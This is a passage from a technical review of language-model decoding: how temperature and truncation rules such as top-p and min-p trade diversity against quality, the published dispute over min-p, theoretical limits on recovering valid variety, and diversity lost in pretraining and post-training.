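In the same experiments, Qwen3-4B unexpectedly gave less varied answers at T = 1.5 than at its default settings. On 100 prompts from NoveltyBench, which groups equivalent answers, the average number of different answers out of 20 fell from 10.96 to 7.38. Embedding distance also fell, from 0.30 to 0.25, and quality fell from 6.72 to 6.51. The number of different answers varied widely from prompt to prompt, but with 100 prompts, chance is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

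Top-p sampling can cancel the diversity that a higher temperature would add. At 0.9, top-p keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 90% and discards the rest. If one token still holds more than 90% after the temperature has flattened the distribution, only that token remains. Suppose a model gives "apple" 99.8% and a single rival 0.2%. A temperature of 1.5 lowers "apple" to 98.4%, but top-p at 0.9 then removes the rival. At a temperature of 1 without top-p, the rival would turn up about once in 500 draws. A long answer contains many such near-certain steps, and a rare choice at any of them can lead to a different answer.

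So the result does not show that a high temperature by itself reduces the number of different answers. Separating the effects of temperature and top-p would take a run at T = 1.5 without top-p and another at T = 1 with it. For DeepSeek-V3.2, which had no added top-p at T = 1.5, the number of different answers rose instead, from 17.87 to 19.28. That rise isn't clear evidence of more good ideas, because the count was already close to its maximum of 20 and a damaged answer can count as a new one. The Qwen figures do show that a user who raises the temperature while leaving a strict cut-off in place may get less variety.

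### Reasoning problems

In mathematics, one wrong token can make the rest of a solution wrong. There are usually several good ways to begin a solution, and trying different ones may help, but after "17 × 23 =" only 391 is correct. If a single temperature is used for the whole answer, raising it to vary the opening also makes arithmetic errors more likely.

Troshin and colleagues (2025) proposed switching the temperature by context, sampling at a high temperature where variety seems safe and decoding greedily where a random choice would probably cause an error. This depends on recognizing the risky positions in advance, and the model's probabilities are only a partial guide. Probability can be spread over many tokens either because several continuations are good or because the model hasn't learned which one is right.

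### Which commercial models still accept the setting

People who run a downloadable model themselves control the decoder, so they can choose any temperature. Users of commercial models can choose only the temperatures that the company's interface accepts, and some companies have begun to remove the setting.

Anthropic has gone furthest in restricting sampling settings. Since Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026 (Anthropic, *Release notes*, 2026), its new models have generally rejected requests that change the temperature, top-p or top-k. Anthropic specifies that any non-default value returns an error on Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. The restriction then spread to its cheaper models. The *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* lists sampling settings among the settings that cause an error, and the *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) state that they can cause one on Claude Haiku 5.5, released on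 October 7.

Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest public Claude model, has the same restriction. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit temperature, top-p, and top-k. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* page, developers who use the preceding version on Amazon's cloud service can't set top-k at all, and the only values they can enter are 1.0 for temperature and 0.99 for top-p. Developers can still adjust how much Fable 5.2 reasons before it answers, but that "effort" setting does not control randomness.

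Some older Claude models still let users change sampling settings. According to a release note of November 3, 2026, text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 might not carry Anthropic's watermark, a hidden sign that AI wrote it, if the request changes a sampling setting. This implies that Sonnet 4.6 still accepts such requests.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 accepted a temperature setting only when its reasoning was off. Even when a request with a temperature goes through, the setting may have no effect, as Parikh found with the newer GPT models. Google has been more permissive, at least with older models. The sample code in Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* sets a temperature of 0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

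These restrictions also affect research, because without a temperature setting, nobody outside the company can vary temperature to trace a model's quality-diversity frontier. Zhang, Xin and Zhong tested four models but could include a high-temperature run for only two. Anthropic's *Migration guide* recommends that developers who relied on the setting steer the model through the prompt instead.

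## Cutting off unlikely tokens: top-k, top-p, min-p and their successors

At a temperature of 2, nonsense takes nearly two thirds of the probability in the fruit example. Truncation is the usual remedy. Before each draw, the decoder picks a set A of tokens to keep, sets the probability of every other token to zero, and rescales the rest so that they add up to one again:

p′ᵢ = pᵢ / (total probability of A) if token i is in A, otherwise 0

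The rules differ in how they pick A. Most keep every token down to some point in the ranking, which amounts to guessing where the acceptable tokens end.

### The three common rules

Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens, with the same k at every step, even though the number of acceptable tokens changes constantly. A k of 40 keeps 39 wrong tokens after "17 × 23 =" but removes most of the hundreds of words that could begin a story.

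*What Do You Get When You Cross Beam Search with Nucleus Sampling?* (2021) defines top-p, or nucleus, sampling as keeping the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to more than p. The set is smaller when the probability is concentrated on fewer tokens. Top-p sampling assumes that unacceptable tokens always hold about 1 − p of the probability, or 10% when p is 0.9.

Min-p compares each token with the most likely one:

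keep token i if pᵢ ≥ b × (probability of the most likely token)

*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) recommends a b between 0.05 and 0.1. The assumption is that a token is acceptable if it is at least a fixed fraction as likely as the most likely token. Baker devised the rule and shared it with hobbyists who run open models, and it spread among them before the paper appeared. The same threshold was already part of contrastive decoding, a more complicated method that compares a strong model with a weak one.

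### The fruit example, and why order matters

The table shows what each rule keeps at T = 1, and what it keeps if the decoder applies a temperature of 2 first.

| Rule | Kept at T = 1 | Kept after T = 2 | Chance of nonsense after T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | all 1,004 tokens | all 1,004 tokens | 64.5% |
| Top-k, k = 4 | four fruits | four fruits | 0% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | apple, banana, orange | four fruits and about 845 nonsense tokens | 61% |
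| Min-p, b = 0.1 | apple, banana, orange | four fruits | 0% |

At T = 1, apple and banana add up to 0.85, and orange takes the total to 0.95, so top-p stops there and excludes mango, at 0.04. Min-p also excludes mango, because its threshold is 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.07. Top-k keeps exactly the right tokens, but only because k was chosen knowing which tokens were right. With k = 50, it would admit 46 nonsense tokens, which would make up 7.7% of answers once T = 2 is applied.

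At T = 2, the four fruits hold only 35.5% of the probability. To pass 90%, top-p needs another 54.5%, so it keeps 845 nonsense tokens with a probability of 0.0645% each. The min-p threshold falls with apple's probability, to 1.7%, so min-p keeps mango, now at 4.1%, and still excludes all the nonsense tokens. Combining a high temperature with a suitable cut-off can therefore add diversity without adding nonsense. Four draws from the tokens min-p keeps give 2.5 different fruits on average, compared with 1.96 from the original model.

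Reversing the order changes the result for top-p and min-p. If either acts first, it keeps apple, banana and orange, and the temperature then flattens their probabilities to 54%, 25% and 21%. This rules out nonsense, but also mango. The order makes no difference to top-k, because temperature never changes the ranking.

When temperature is applied before min-p, a token survives if its original probability is at least bᵀ times that of the most likely token. With b = 0.1, the cut-off is a tenth at T = 1, a hundredth at T = 2 and a thousandth at T = 3. Min-p tolerates much higher temperatures than top-p, but it also fails if T is high enough. Each of the 1,000 nonsense tokens in the example is 1/70,000 as likely as apple, so they all survive once T passes about 4.85 with b = 0.1, or about 3.7 with b = 0.05.

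Nguyen and colleagues give an example in which a real model predicts the next word after a rainbow is described as the refraction, reflection and dispersion of. At T = 1, the model gives "light" a probability of 98.3%. At T = 3, "light" has a probability of 38% under top-p, which also keeps candidates such as "water" and "a". Min-p keeps only "light" (81%) and "sunlight" (19%).

### Newer rules

Meister and colleagues proposed locally typical sampling in 2023. According to Zhou, Keuper and Fritz (2024), in *Balancing Diversity and Risk in LLM Sampling*, the method is based on the premise that generated text should carry information at about the same rate as human text. The surprise of a token with probability p is −ln p, and the entropy of the distribution is the average surprise. The decoder keeps the tokens whose surprise is closest to the entropy, adding them until their total probability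 reaches a chosen threshold. This can remove the most likely token. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.3 and 70 others have 0.01 each. The entropy is 3.58. The most likely token has a surprise of 1.20 and the others have 4.61, so the others are closer to the entropy. With a threshold of 50%, the decoder keeps 50 of them and drops the most likely token.

Eta sampling, which Hewitt, Manning and Liang introduced in 2022, uses a minimum probability that falls when the model is uncertain. The minimum is the smaller of ε and √ε × exp(−entropy). With ε = 0.0009, eta sampling keeps exactly the four fruits at T = 1. At T = 2, the entropy rises from 1.0 to 5.5, which lowers the minimum to about 0.00012 and lets every nonsense token through. The minimum falls even though the added entropy comes from the temperature rather than from the model's own uncertainty. Epsilon sampling, a simpler version,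 always uses ε as the minimum.

Top-n-sigma works on the scores before the softmax, and keeps every token whose score is within n standard deviations of the highest. Temperature divides all the scores, and therefore their standard deviation, by the same number, so the rule keeps the same tokens at every temperature. The fruit example is too artificial to show the rule at its best. Its nonsense tokens all share one score, so the standard deviation is only 0.61, and n = 1 keeps only apple.

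Top-H, from 2025, limits the entropy of the tokens it keeps. It adds tokens from most to least probable as long as the entropy of their rescaled probabilities stays below a fixed fraction of the original entropy. In the fruit example, the original entropy is 1.01, so a fraction of 0.8 sets the limit at 0.81. The top three fruits have an entropy of 0.75 and the top four have 0.89, so mango is again excluded.

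### Degenerate text and the likelihood trap

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) showed in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that searching for the most probable text, instead of sampling, fails for open-ended writing. Beam search, which extends several partial texts at once and keeps the most probable ones, produced text that was bland, incoherent or stuck in repetitive loops, even though the models were good. Sampling from the full distribution had a different problem, because it included what they called an "unreliable tail" of improbable tokens. They designed nucleus sampling to avoid both problems, and reported that it produced long texts that were high quality by human judgment and as diverse as human writing.

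*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) later gave a theoretical reason why truncation helps. It proved that a probability threshold can guarantee that every token drawn has a probability above zero in the true distribution of language, which the model is trying to match. The guarantee is modest, since a token can be possible in real text and still be a poor choice. A threshold may also discard many good tokens. The paper therefore introduced a second method, which uses a known limitation of the softmax step to certify that some tokens have a true probability above zero without relying on a threshold. This method did better than threshold rules at settings close to greedy decoding.

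Earlier studies compared these rules without matching them for diversity. *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020) compared temperature, top-k and top-p along the whole frontier between diversity and quality. The researchers used GPT-2, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019, to continue 48 prompts of 20 words each by 30 tokens. For each method, they tried five settings between greedy decoding and unrestricted sampling. Crowdworkers rated nearly 10,000 continuations, five at a time, and the researchers turned the ratings into more than 38,000 pairwise comparisons. They measured diversity as the entropy of the texts each setting produced.

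At equal entropy, the three methods gave text of similar quality over a wide range. Quality differed only at low entropy, where top-p did best, followed by top-k and then temperature. Some of the similarity at high diversity follows from the design, because all three methods become unrestricted sampling at that end of the range. The study also tested no temperature above 1, so it does not show how well a high temperature works with a cut-off, the combination that later rules were designed to improve.

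Zhang and colleagues also measured the problem that Holtzman and colleagues had described. They had people rate 100 continuations that ranged from very improbable to very probable. Quality rose with probability up to a log-likelihood of about −58 and then fell, a decline they named the likelihood trap. The least probable continuations contained strings of unrelated words and broken names. One of the most probable, about the Atlanta Falcons football team, finished its sentence and then repeated the prompt.

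The trap also affects global temperature, the method from the previous section that reweights complete texts. Zhang and colleagues found a way to apply it exactly. They generated ordinary samples, discarded any with a log-likelihood above the point where quality began to fall, and accepted the rest with a probability that increased with their likelihood. At T = 0.5, a text half as likely as the limit had a 50% chance of acceptance. This "selective sampling" did worse than all the ordinary methods, probably in part because it used the same limit for every prompt, which removed almost nothing for some prompts and nearly half the samples for others. But the result also suggests that good text needs each token to be reasonable in its place, which a high total probability doesn't ensure.

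### Comparing rules by diversity and risk

Human ratings are expensive, so Zhou and colleagues looked for a way to compare truncation rules without generating any text. They arranged the sentences of English Wikipedia into a tree in which every branch is a word that follows a given sentence opening. For each of 593 openings, they found how far down a model's ranking a rule would have to go to include every word that Wikipedia contains at that point. They took this as the ideal size of the kept set, and defined two quantities:

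recall = (size of kept set) / (ideal size), or 1 if that is smaller

risk = (size of kept set) / (ideal size) − 1, or 0 if that is larger

If the ideal size is 40, a rule that keeps 30 tokens has a recall of 0.75 and a risk of 0, while one that keeps 120 has a recall of 1 and a risk of 2. The researchers tuned every rule to the same average risk and then compared recall. They also measured how much the risk varied between openings, since a single step that keeps far too many tokens can ruin a text. The table gives their results for Llama 3 70B at an average risk of 5.

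| Rule | Setting | Average recall | Standard error of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive sampling | 0.00014 | 0.353 | 0.79 |
| Mirostat | 5.91 | 0.332 | 0.71 |
| Top-k | k = 60 | 0.295 | 0.58 |
| Eta | 0.014 | 0.295 | 2.23 |
| Top-p | p = 0.758 | 0.237 | 2.39 |

Adaptive sampling is designed to keep the entropy of the truncated distribution close to that of the original. Mirostat adjusts its cut-off as the text grows to hold the average surprise near a target. Zhou and colleagues recommend these two methods and rank top-p last, behind top-k, the fixed cut-off it was meant to improve on. The likely reason, as in the fruit example, is that top-p must include many tokens to reach its total when probability is spread thinly. Even an average risk of 15 corresponds to a p of only 0.87 for this model, so the popular setting of 0.9 is riskier.

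This seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, whose raters preferred top-p at low diversity. But Zhou and colleagues' risk score counts tokens and ignores their probabilities, so a thousand extra tokens with a combined probability of 1% raise it a lot, even though a reader would rarely see one. The score can also count acceptable words as risks if they don't appear in Wikipedia.

Zhou and colleagues found mixed support on real tasks for their ranking, which was based on sentence openings in an encyclopedia. With GPT-2 XL on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, top-k scored 43.6% at an average risk of 5, and top-p scored 37.8%. But with Llama 2 7B on a set of simple programming problems, top-p scored 21.1%, Mirostat scored 8.8%, and greedy decoding scored highest at 24.0%, so the ranking evidently does not carry over to code. The tests did not include min-p.

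### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen and colleagues argued that min-p improves both quality and diversity, especially at high temperatures. Their paper had the 18th-highest review score at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference, and the organizers chose it for an oral presentation. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, re-examined the paper's four lines of evidence and found that none of them supported its main conclusion.

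The first was a human study in which Llama 3 70B answered the prompt "Write me a creative story?" under different samplers, at temperatures of 1, 2 and 3. Each sampler had a "low diversity" setting (0.1 for top-p, 0.2 for min-p) and a "high diversity" setting (0.9 for top-p, 0.05 for min-p). Fifty-four people read three short samples for each combination and rated their quality and diversity from 1 to 10. The original paper reported that min-p scored consistently higher than top-p, and that a statistical test confirmed the difference.

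Schaeffer and colleagues found that the paper had left out a third of the participants' scores, those for ordinary sampling with no truncation. The paper's single statistical test had also pooled all the settings, including top-p at 0.1, which is close to greedy decoding. That setting's diversity ratings were around 2, which lowered the average for top-p. Schaeffer and colleagues ran 12 separate tests of whether min-p beat a rival in the high-diversity settings. Five were significant at the 5% level, but only one remained so after a correction for running 12 tests. In that one, min-p had better quality than ordinary sampling at T = 3. In the written comments, more participants preferred ordinary sampling than preferred min-p.

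After these criticisms, Nguyen and colleagues added the missing scores to their table and ran a new study. They used different software, had people read one complete story per setting, and told them to penalize incoherence. In the first study, people had given 7 or 8 out of 10 to a passage that included the phrase "water cascader down massive cavern". The new results, as quality and then diversity, were:

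| T | Top-p 0.9 | Min-p 0.1 | Top-p 0.95 | Min-p 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.67, 6.23 | 7.57, 6.97 | 7.20, 6.53 | 7.33, 6.63 |
| 2 | 7.37, 6.97 | 7.50, 7.10 | 1.37, 1.37 | 6.03, 7.80 (disputed) |
| 3 | 1.23, 1.27 | 5.80, 5.90 | 1.03, 1.07 | 1.27, 1.30 |

Nguyen and colleagues point to the results at T = 3, where min-p at 0.1 is the only readable option. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that nobody needs to use T = 3, because lower temperatures give better scores on both measures. Min-p has the highest quality score in the study, 7.57, but ordinary sampling at T = 1 scored 7.43 in the same comparison, and the gap is smaller than the standard error of either score.

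Schaeffer and colleagues calculate from the published data that the disputed 7.80 should be 5.80, although the revised paper still prints 7.80. With a score of 5.80, min-p at a high temperature gave less diverse output than T = 1, whereas 7.80 would have made it the most diverse setting in the study. It is also unclear what these diversity scores measure, because readers saw only one story per setting and had no set of stories to compare.

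Nguyen and colleagues attribute the first study's milder results to the order of operations. They write that the earlier software, Hugging Face's Transformers library, applied temperature after truncation, but elsewhere in the paper they say it applies temperature first. The order also can't explain why ordinary sampling at T = 3 fell from 6.83 in the first study to 1.03 in the second, because ordinary sampling has no truncation step. The longer stories and stricter instructions may account for some of that drop. The first set-up may also have applied some cut-off by default.

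The second line of evidence was accuracy on two benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Mistral 7B at T = 1.5 scored 18.4% with min-p and 0.7% with top-p. Both scores are far below the 39.4% the model reached with greedy decoding. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, min-p scored 24.6% at T = 3 and top-p 0.5%. Guessing among GPQA's four options would score 25%, so the comparison shows that min-p kept the answers readable, but not that it preserved any knowledge of science.

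The strictness of a setting can matter more than the choice of rule. In the appendix of the min-p paper, Mistral 7B at T = 2 scored 0% on GSM8K with top-p at 0.9, but 30.4% with top-p at 0.5 and top-k at 10 together. Min-p at 0.7 scored 40.4% even at T = 3, but by the formula above, that setting keeps only tokens at least 0.7³, or about a third, as likely as the most likely token, so it removes most of the randomness that the higher temperature adds.

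Schaeffer and colleagues therefore compared the samplers with equal amounts of tuning. They ran GSM8K on models from four families, using 31 temperatures and six cut-off values for each truncation rule, then compared each sampler's best score from the same number of randomly chosen settings. Min-p scored about the same as the others. When Nguyen and colleagues objected to the prompt format, Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the test with another format, and min-p scored higher than the other samplers for 2 of 12 models.

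That answers the claim of higher accuracy, but not every claim about the trade-off, because the sweep did not measure diversity and the best accuracy usually comes at low temperatures, where truncation hardly matters. Nguyen and colleagues plotted accuracy against diversity for Mistral 7B on GSM8K, with 20 settings each for min-p and top-p, and min-p had the better frontier. This is their strongest evidence, but it covers one small model on one benchmark, and they measured diversity as the spread of embeddings of correct answers.

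In the third line of evidence, a language model judged creative writing. It compared each sampler's output with ordinary sampling at T = 1, and never compared min-p with top-p directly. Schaeffer and colleagues found that min-p had been tested at about twice as many settings as top-p and ten times as many as ordinary sampling. The min-p paper had also reported the higher of two scores for min-p and the lower of two for top-p. The revised version corrects the top-p figure. Its best result is a 56.5% win rate for min-p at T = 1.5, the highest among about 40 configurations. A repeat with a different random seed gave 52.9%. The best top-p result was 51.3%, with a margin of error of 3.7 points.

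Finally, the original paper cited min-p's popularity, claiming that 54,000 GitHub repositories used it, with 1.1 million stars between them. Schaeffer and colleagues added up the stars of the leading language-model repositories and got only 453,000. Nguyen and colleagues withdrew the claim, which had come from a search with many false matches. They now cite the popularity of software that offers min-p as an option. Schaeffer and colleagues liken this to "publishing a book and then claiming credit for the library".

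Min-p is still a sensible safeguard at high temperatures, and it takes almost no computation. However, the evidence doesn't support the claim that it beats a well-chosen ordinary setting. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that all the samplers perform about equally well after equal tuning, but they say this needs more research.

### Extreme temperature with a short list of tokens

If a cut-off could reliably separate good tokens from bad ones, the decoder could choose almost evenly among the good ones. Geng and colleagues tried this in October 2026 with GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They set the temperature to 3 or 5 and limited sampling to the 10 or 20 most likely tokens, with top-p also set to 0.95. The table gives the Vendi score of the answers that passed their quality gate, out of 128 answers per prompt.

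| Setting | Chat | Creative writing | Image generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1, ordinary sampling | 2.41 | 5.25 | 4.01 |
| T = 3, k = 10 | 3.28 | 3.07 | 4.66 |
| T = 3, k = 20 | 3.46 | 0.44 | 4.93 |
| T = 5, k = 10 | 3.19 | 0.31 | 4.90 |
| T = 5, k = 20 | 2.15 | 0.03 | 4.99 |

On chat prompts, the best setting raised the effective number of acceptable answers by about one, and the most extreme setting lowered it. Creative writing got worse at every setting. An average Vendi score of 0.03 implies that at most 3% of the prompts had even one story good enough to count, because any set with at least one answer scores 1 or more. Stories are long, and at many steps only one or two tokens fit. At those steps, a list of 20 tokens is mostly errors, and a temperature of 5 makes the decoder pick them often.

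Images improved modestly. In that test, the language model only expanded a short request into a detailed caption, and a separate model drew the picture. The improvement may have been modest because the image model could draw something suitable even from a damaged caption, but Geng and colleagues did not test this.

They repeated the experiment with Inkling Large, another open-weight model, and the pattern was similar but more severe. Chat rose from 2.54 to 3.07 at the mildest setting and fell to 0.42 at the most extreme, while creative writing dropped from 5.45 to 2.56 and then to zero. A better k would help at some steps and hurt at others, and the next section gives a proof that any cut-off by rank has this limitation.

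## Why changing token probabilities recovers so little valid variety

Temperature changes the gaps between token probabilities but not their ranking, and a cut-off keeps only the top-ranked tokens. Neither recovers much valid variety if good tokens rank below bad ones, or if one good token has nearly all the probability. Banayeeanzade and colleagues treat these as two separate faults in a model's next-token distribution and call them the main obstacle to varied output.

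### Order and shape

A token is valid at some point in a text if at least one valid answer continues with it. A distribution has good order calibration if every valid token is at least as likely as every invalid one. It has good shape calibration if each token's probability is proportional to the number of valid answers it leads to. Suppose the valid answers are "Mango" and ten others that all begin with "The". A model with perfect shape calibration would begin with "The" ten times in eleven, which makes all eleven answers equally likely.

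The order in the fruit example is perfect. All four fruits rank above all 1,000 nonsense tokens, so a cut-off after the fourth token separates them exactly. But the shape is poor, because apple has a probability of 0.70 and mango only 0.04, when each fruit should have 0.25.

Suppose a different model gives each of the four fruits a probability of 0.15 and "carrot" 0.40. The fruits are equally likely, but any cut-off that keeps a fruit also keeps "carrot". Raising the temperature helps only a little, because with five tokens to choose from, "carrot" still makes up at least a fifth of the draws. Strictly speaking, this model's shape calibration is also imperfect, since an invalid token leads to no valid answers and should have a probability of zero. Perfect shape calibration therefore implies perfect order calibration, but not the other way round.

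### How a cut-off loses valid answers

Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that small errors in token ranking add up over a long answer, for a decoder that keeps the top-ranked tokens at each step and picks evenly among them. Precision at a step is the share of kept tokens that are valid. Recall is the share of still-possible valid answers that remain possible after the other tokens are dropped.

Precision and recall both multiply from step to step. If precision is 99% at each of ten steps, about 90% of the answers are valid (0.99¹⁰). If recall is 90% at each of those steps, only 35% of the valid answers are still reachable at the end (0.9¹⁰).

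The theorem calls a step hard if high precision there always costs some recall. More exactly, whenever precision is at least e^(−η), recall is at most e^(−ρ), for two fixed positive numbers η and ρ. If an answer has m hard steps and the decoder's answers are valid with probability at least 1 − δ, then

share of valid answers still reachable ≤ exp(−ρ × [m − ln(1/(1 − δ)) / η])

as long as the part in square brackets is positive. The fraction in the brackets limits the number of hard steps at which the decoder can afford low precision. Each of those steps uses up part of a fixed allowance for errors, and every other hard step loses valid answers.

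For example, suppose keeping precision at 99% or better always excludes 10% of the valid continuations, and the user wants 90% of answers to be valid. The decoder can then fall below 99% precision at no more than ten hard steps.

| Hard steps in the answer | Valid answers still reachable, at most |
|---|---|
| 20 | 37% |
| 50 | 1.6% |
| 100 | 0.008% |

The result covers every rule that keeps only tokens above some rank, even if the cut-off changes at each step. But it assumes that hard steps occur, so its practical importance depends on how common they are in real text. It also counts all tokens equally, but real decoders pick likelier tokens more often, so a bad token far down the ranking is less harmful.

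Even a tiny share of the valid answers can contain a very large number of texts. If a text has 100 steps with 50 valid tokens at each, and the cut-off drops 5 of them at each step, only about 0.003% of the valid texts remain, but that is still 45¹⁰⁰ texts. Losing the rest would matter to someone who wants ten stories only if the lost texts differed in content from those that remain.

### What temperature costs at each step

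A second theorem shows that raising the temperature produces more invalid answers even when the model ranks every valid token above every invalid one. It assumes that each token is q times as likely as the one ranked just above it, where q is less than 1, that all valid answers have the same length, and that the number of valid tokens, v, depends only on the position in the answer. Raising the temperature moves q closer to 1, which evens out the probabilities of the valid tokens but also makes invalid tokens more likely.

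With a large vocabulary, the chance of drawing a valid token at one step is 1 − q^v. For a whole answer to be valid with probability at least 1 − ε, each step must be valid with at least that probability, so q^v can be at most ε. This limits how evenly probability can be spread across the valid tokens.

With four valid tokens and a validity of 99%, q can be at most 0.01^(1/4), or 0.316. At that limit, the four valid tokens share their probability 69%, 22%, 7% and 2%, for an effective number of 2.35 and a diversity of 0.59. Over ten such steps, diversity is at most 0.59¹⁰, or about 0.5%. In general,

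diversity ≤ e^(−m × c(ε))

where m is now the number of steps with at least two valid tokens, and c(ε) is a positive number that approaches ln 2 as ε approaches zero. Under a very strict validity requirement, each of these steps therefore at least halves the limit on diversity.

A small share of the valid texts can still be a large number. Ten steps with four valid choices at each allow about a million valid texts, so a diversity of 0.5% is still an effective number of about 5,200. The theorem explains why changing the temperature recovers only a small fraction of the possible diversity, but not why a model names Zeus every time. A model does that only if its distribution is much sharper than validity requires.

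The theorem's assumptions are only partly realistic. When the researchers fitted curves to three models' scores, those near the top fell roughly in a straight line, which makes probabilities fall by a roughly constant factor, as the theorem assumes. Lower down, the scores fell much more slowly, leaving a long tail that makes a high temperature even riskier. The other assumptions fit real text less well, because the number of valid next words depends on the words already chosen, and answers vary in length. The researchers present the theorem as an explanation of how the trade-off can arise, not as a literal description of language models.

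The theorem also covers only temperature without a cut-off. With a perfect order, a cut-off in the right place would remove the cost.

### Good and bad tokens mixed together

To measure how well real models order their tokens, the researchers had to decide which tokens were valid. They forced a model to continue a text with a particular token, let it finish by greedy decoding, and asked Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to grade the result for grammar, meaning and overall quality. The passing mark was 9 out of 10. The table shows some stories Qwen3.5-35B wrote when they forced the token after "In".

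| Rank of the forced token | Opening of the story | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "In 2045, the last library" | 10 |
| 208 | "Ineeded to write a story" | 7 |
| 507 | "Inebriated by the scent of rain" | 10 |
| 508 | "In", followed by a word in Chinese characters | 5 |
| 10,002 | "In Eco-Station 42" | 10 |
| 23,606 | "In gone, the clock struck thirteen" | 7 |
| 35,007 | "In Darth Vader's castle" | 10 |

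A cut-off low enough to include Darth Vader would also let in many broken openings. The researchers then extended the test to three consecutive tokens, trying 100 candidates from the top 1,000 at each position. Even with the best cut-off at every position, they had to accept some invalid tokens or lose some valid ones, and the trade-off got worse from the first token to the third. Larger models did only slightly better. Across nine sizes of Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 models, recall at 80% precision stayed low and did not rise steadily with size.

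The labels are noisy, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The judge's labels matched human labels on 81% of 100 texts, and GPT-5.4's labels matched the judge's on 73%. Errors at that rate would make even a perfectly ordered list look mixed. How the texts are completed seems to matter less, because ten random completions per token gave nearly the same results as a single greedy one.

The researchers also measured how much the ordering faults reduced variety. They used a filter to allow only tokens labeled valid for the first two tokens of each answer, then let the model finish normally. For the other methods, the table gives the highest diversity at a validity of at least 0.8.

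| Method | Embedding diversity | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for valid tokens | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Top-k | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Min-p | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Top-p | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| No filter | 0.25 | 0.86 |

A large effect from only two tokens suggests that the valid tokens ranked too low lead to different content, not just different wording. However, the filtered and top-k scores each had a spread of about 0.15, twice the gap between the two scores. The filter also seems to have sampled evenly from the valid tokens it found, so some of its advantage may come from correcting the shape of the probability distribution as well as the order of the tokens. The filter is impractical because it has to complete and grade an answer for every candidate token.

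### US states and random digits

Researchers can check validity exactly and separate the two faults when there are few possible answers. Banayeeanzade and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to name a random US state. At each step, they counted the tokens that could lead to a state and kept that number of the model's top-ranked tokens, whether or not those were the same tokens.

With a suitable temperature, validity and diversity both reached 1, which means the model already ranked the valid tokens highest. Top-k, top-p and min-p did worse because their cutoffs did not fall where the valid tokens ended.

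Random digits were harder. Raising the temperature gave a worse trade-off as sequences lengthened from two to four digits, as the theorem predicts. In the paper's main example, knowing the number of valid tokens often brought results close to the ideal across four model families when any digits were allowed, but results fell clearly short when the digits also had to meet a condition on their sum. Knowing how many tokens are valid is enough for a simple list, but not when validity depends on a calculation. For example, if three digits must add up to 10 and the first two are 6 and 3, only 1 is valid, and a model that hasn't done the addition may rank 7 above it.

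### Narrower than the training data

Part of the narrowness of a model's distribution may come from pretraining. In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, Wu and Farnia (2026) compared the output of three open model families with their training data. They took openings of three to five tokens from that data and compared the next two to four tokens in the data with those the models generated. They measured variety with a version of the Vendi score that subtracts the variety already present in the openings.

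| Source of the continuations | OLMo | Pythia | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 339 | 263 | 260 |
| Model, ordinary sampling | 297 | 242 | 239 |
| Model, top-p sampling | 287 | 232 | 230 |
| Model, greedy decoding | 219 | 176 | 179 |

Even with no cut-off, the models' continuations were 8% to 12% less varied than the real ones. The continuations are only a few tokens long, so the gap could be larger or smaller for whole answers. The gap is small compared with the losses in variety that other researchers have found after post-training.

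### What post-training removes

Early evidence came from Kirk and colleagues (2024), who studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers train a scoring model on people's choices between answers, then train the language model to earn high scores. *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka, 2026) reports that Kirk and colleagues found RLHF made answers less varied than supervised fine-tuning did. The loss of variety was greater among answers to the same prompt than among answers to different prompts.

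*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the base model Llama 3.1 with four post-trained versions of it. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the post-trained models strongly favored 7, and Meta's own version gave it most of the time. The base model's answers were spread much more evenly, although 7 was its most common answer too. Post-training seems to have exaggerated a preference the model had already learned from human text.

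West and Potts also had the models play rock paper scissors against a program that could read their move probabilities. The larger base model, with 70 billion parameters, won 34% of rounds and lost 49%, while Meta's post-trained version of it won 17% and lost 67%. In a small contest, human judges found the base models' poems the most original but the post-trained models' poems more pleasant.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* measures how much diversity is lost at each stage of training. The researchers used Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose intermediate versions are public. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured the distance between the answers' embeddings. Two of the training routes have the same three stages: supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization (DPO), and reinforcement learning. DPO trains on pairs of preferred and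 rejected answers without a separate scoring model. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Route | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | none | none | −7 | 93% |

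The Think model lost most of its diversity before any preference training. Its fine-tuning data came from only two other models, while the Instruct model's data came from more sources. The researchers conclude that Think's narrow data caused the early drop. This is plausible but not certain, because Instruct's fine-tuning started from the already fine-tuned Think model, so the two differed in training order as well as data.

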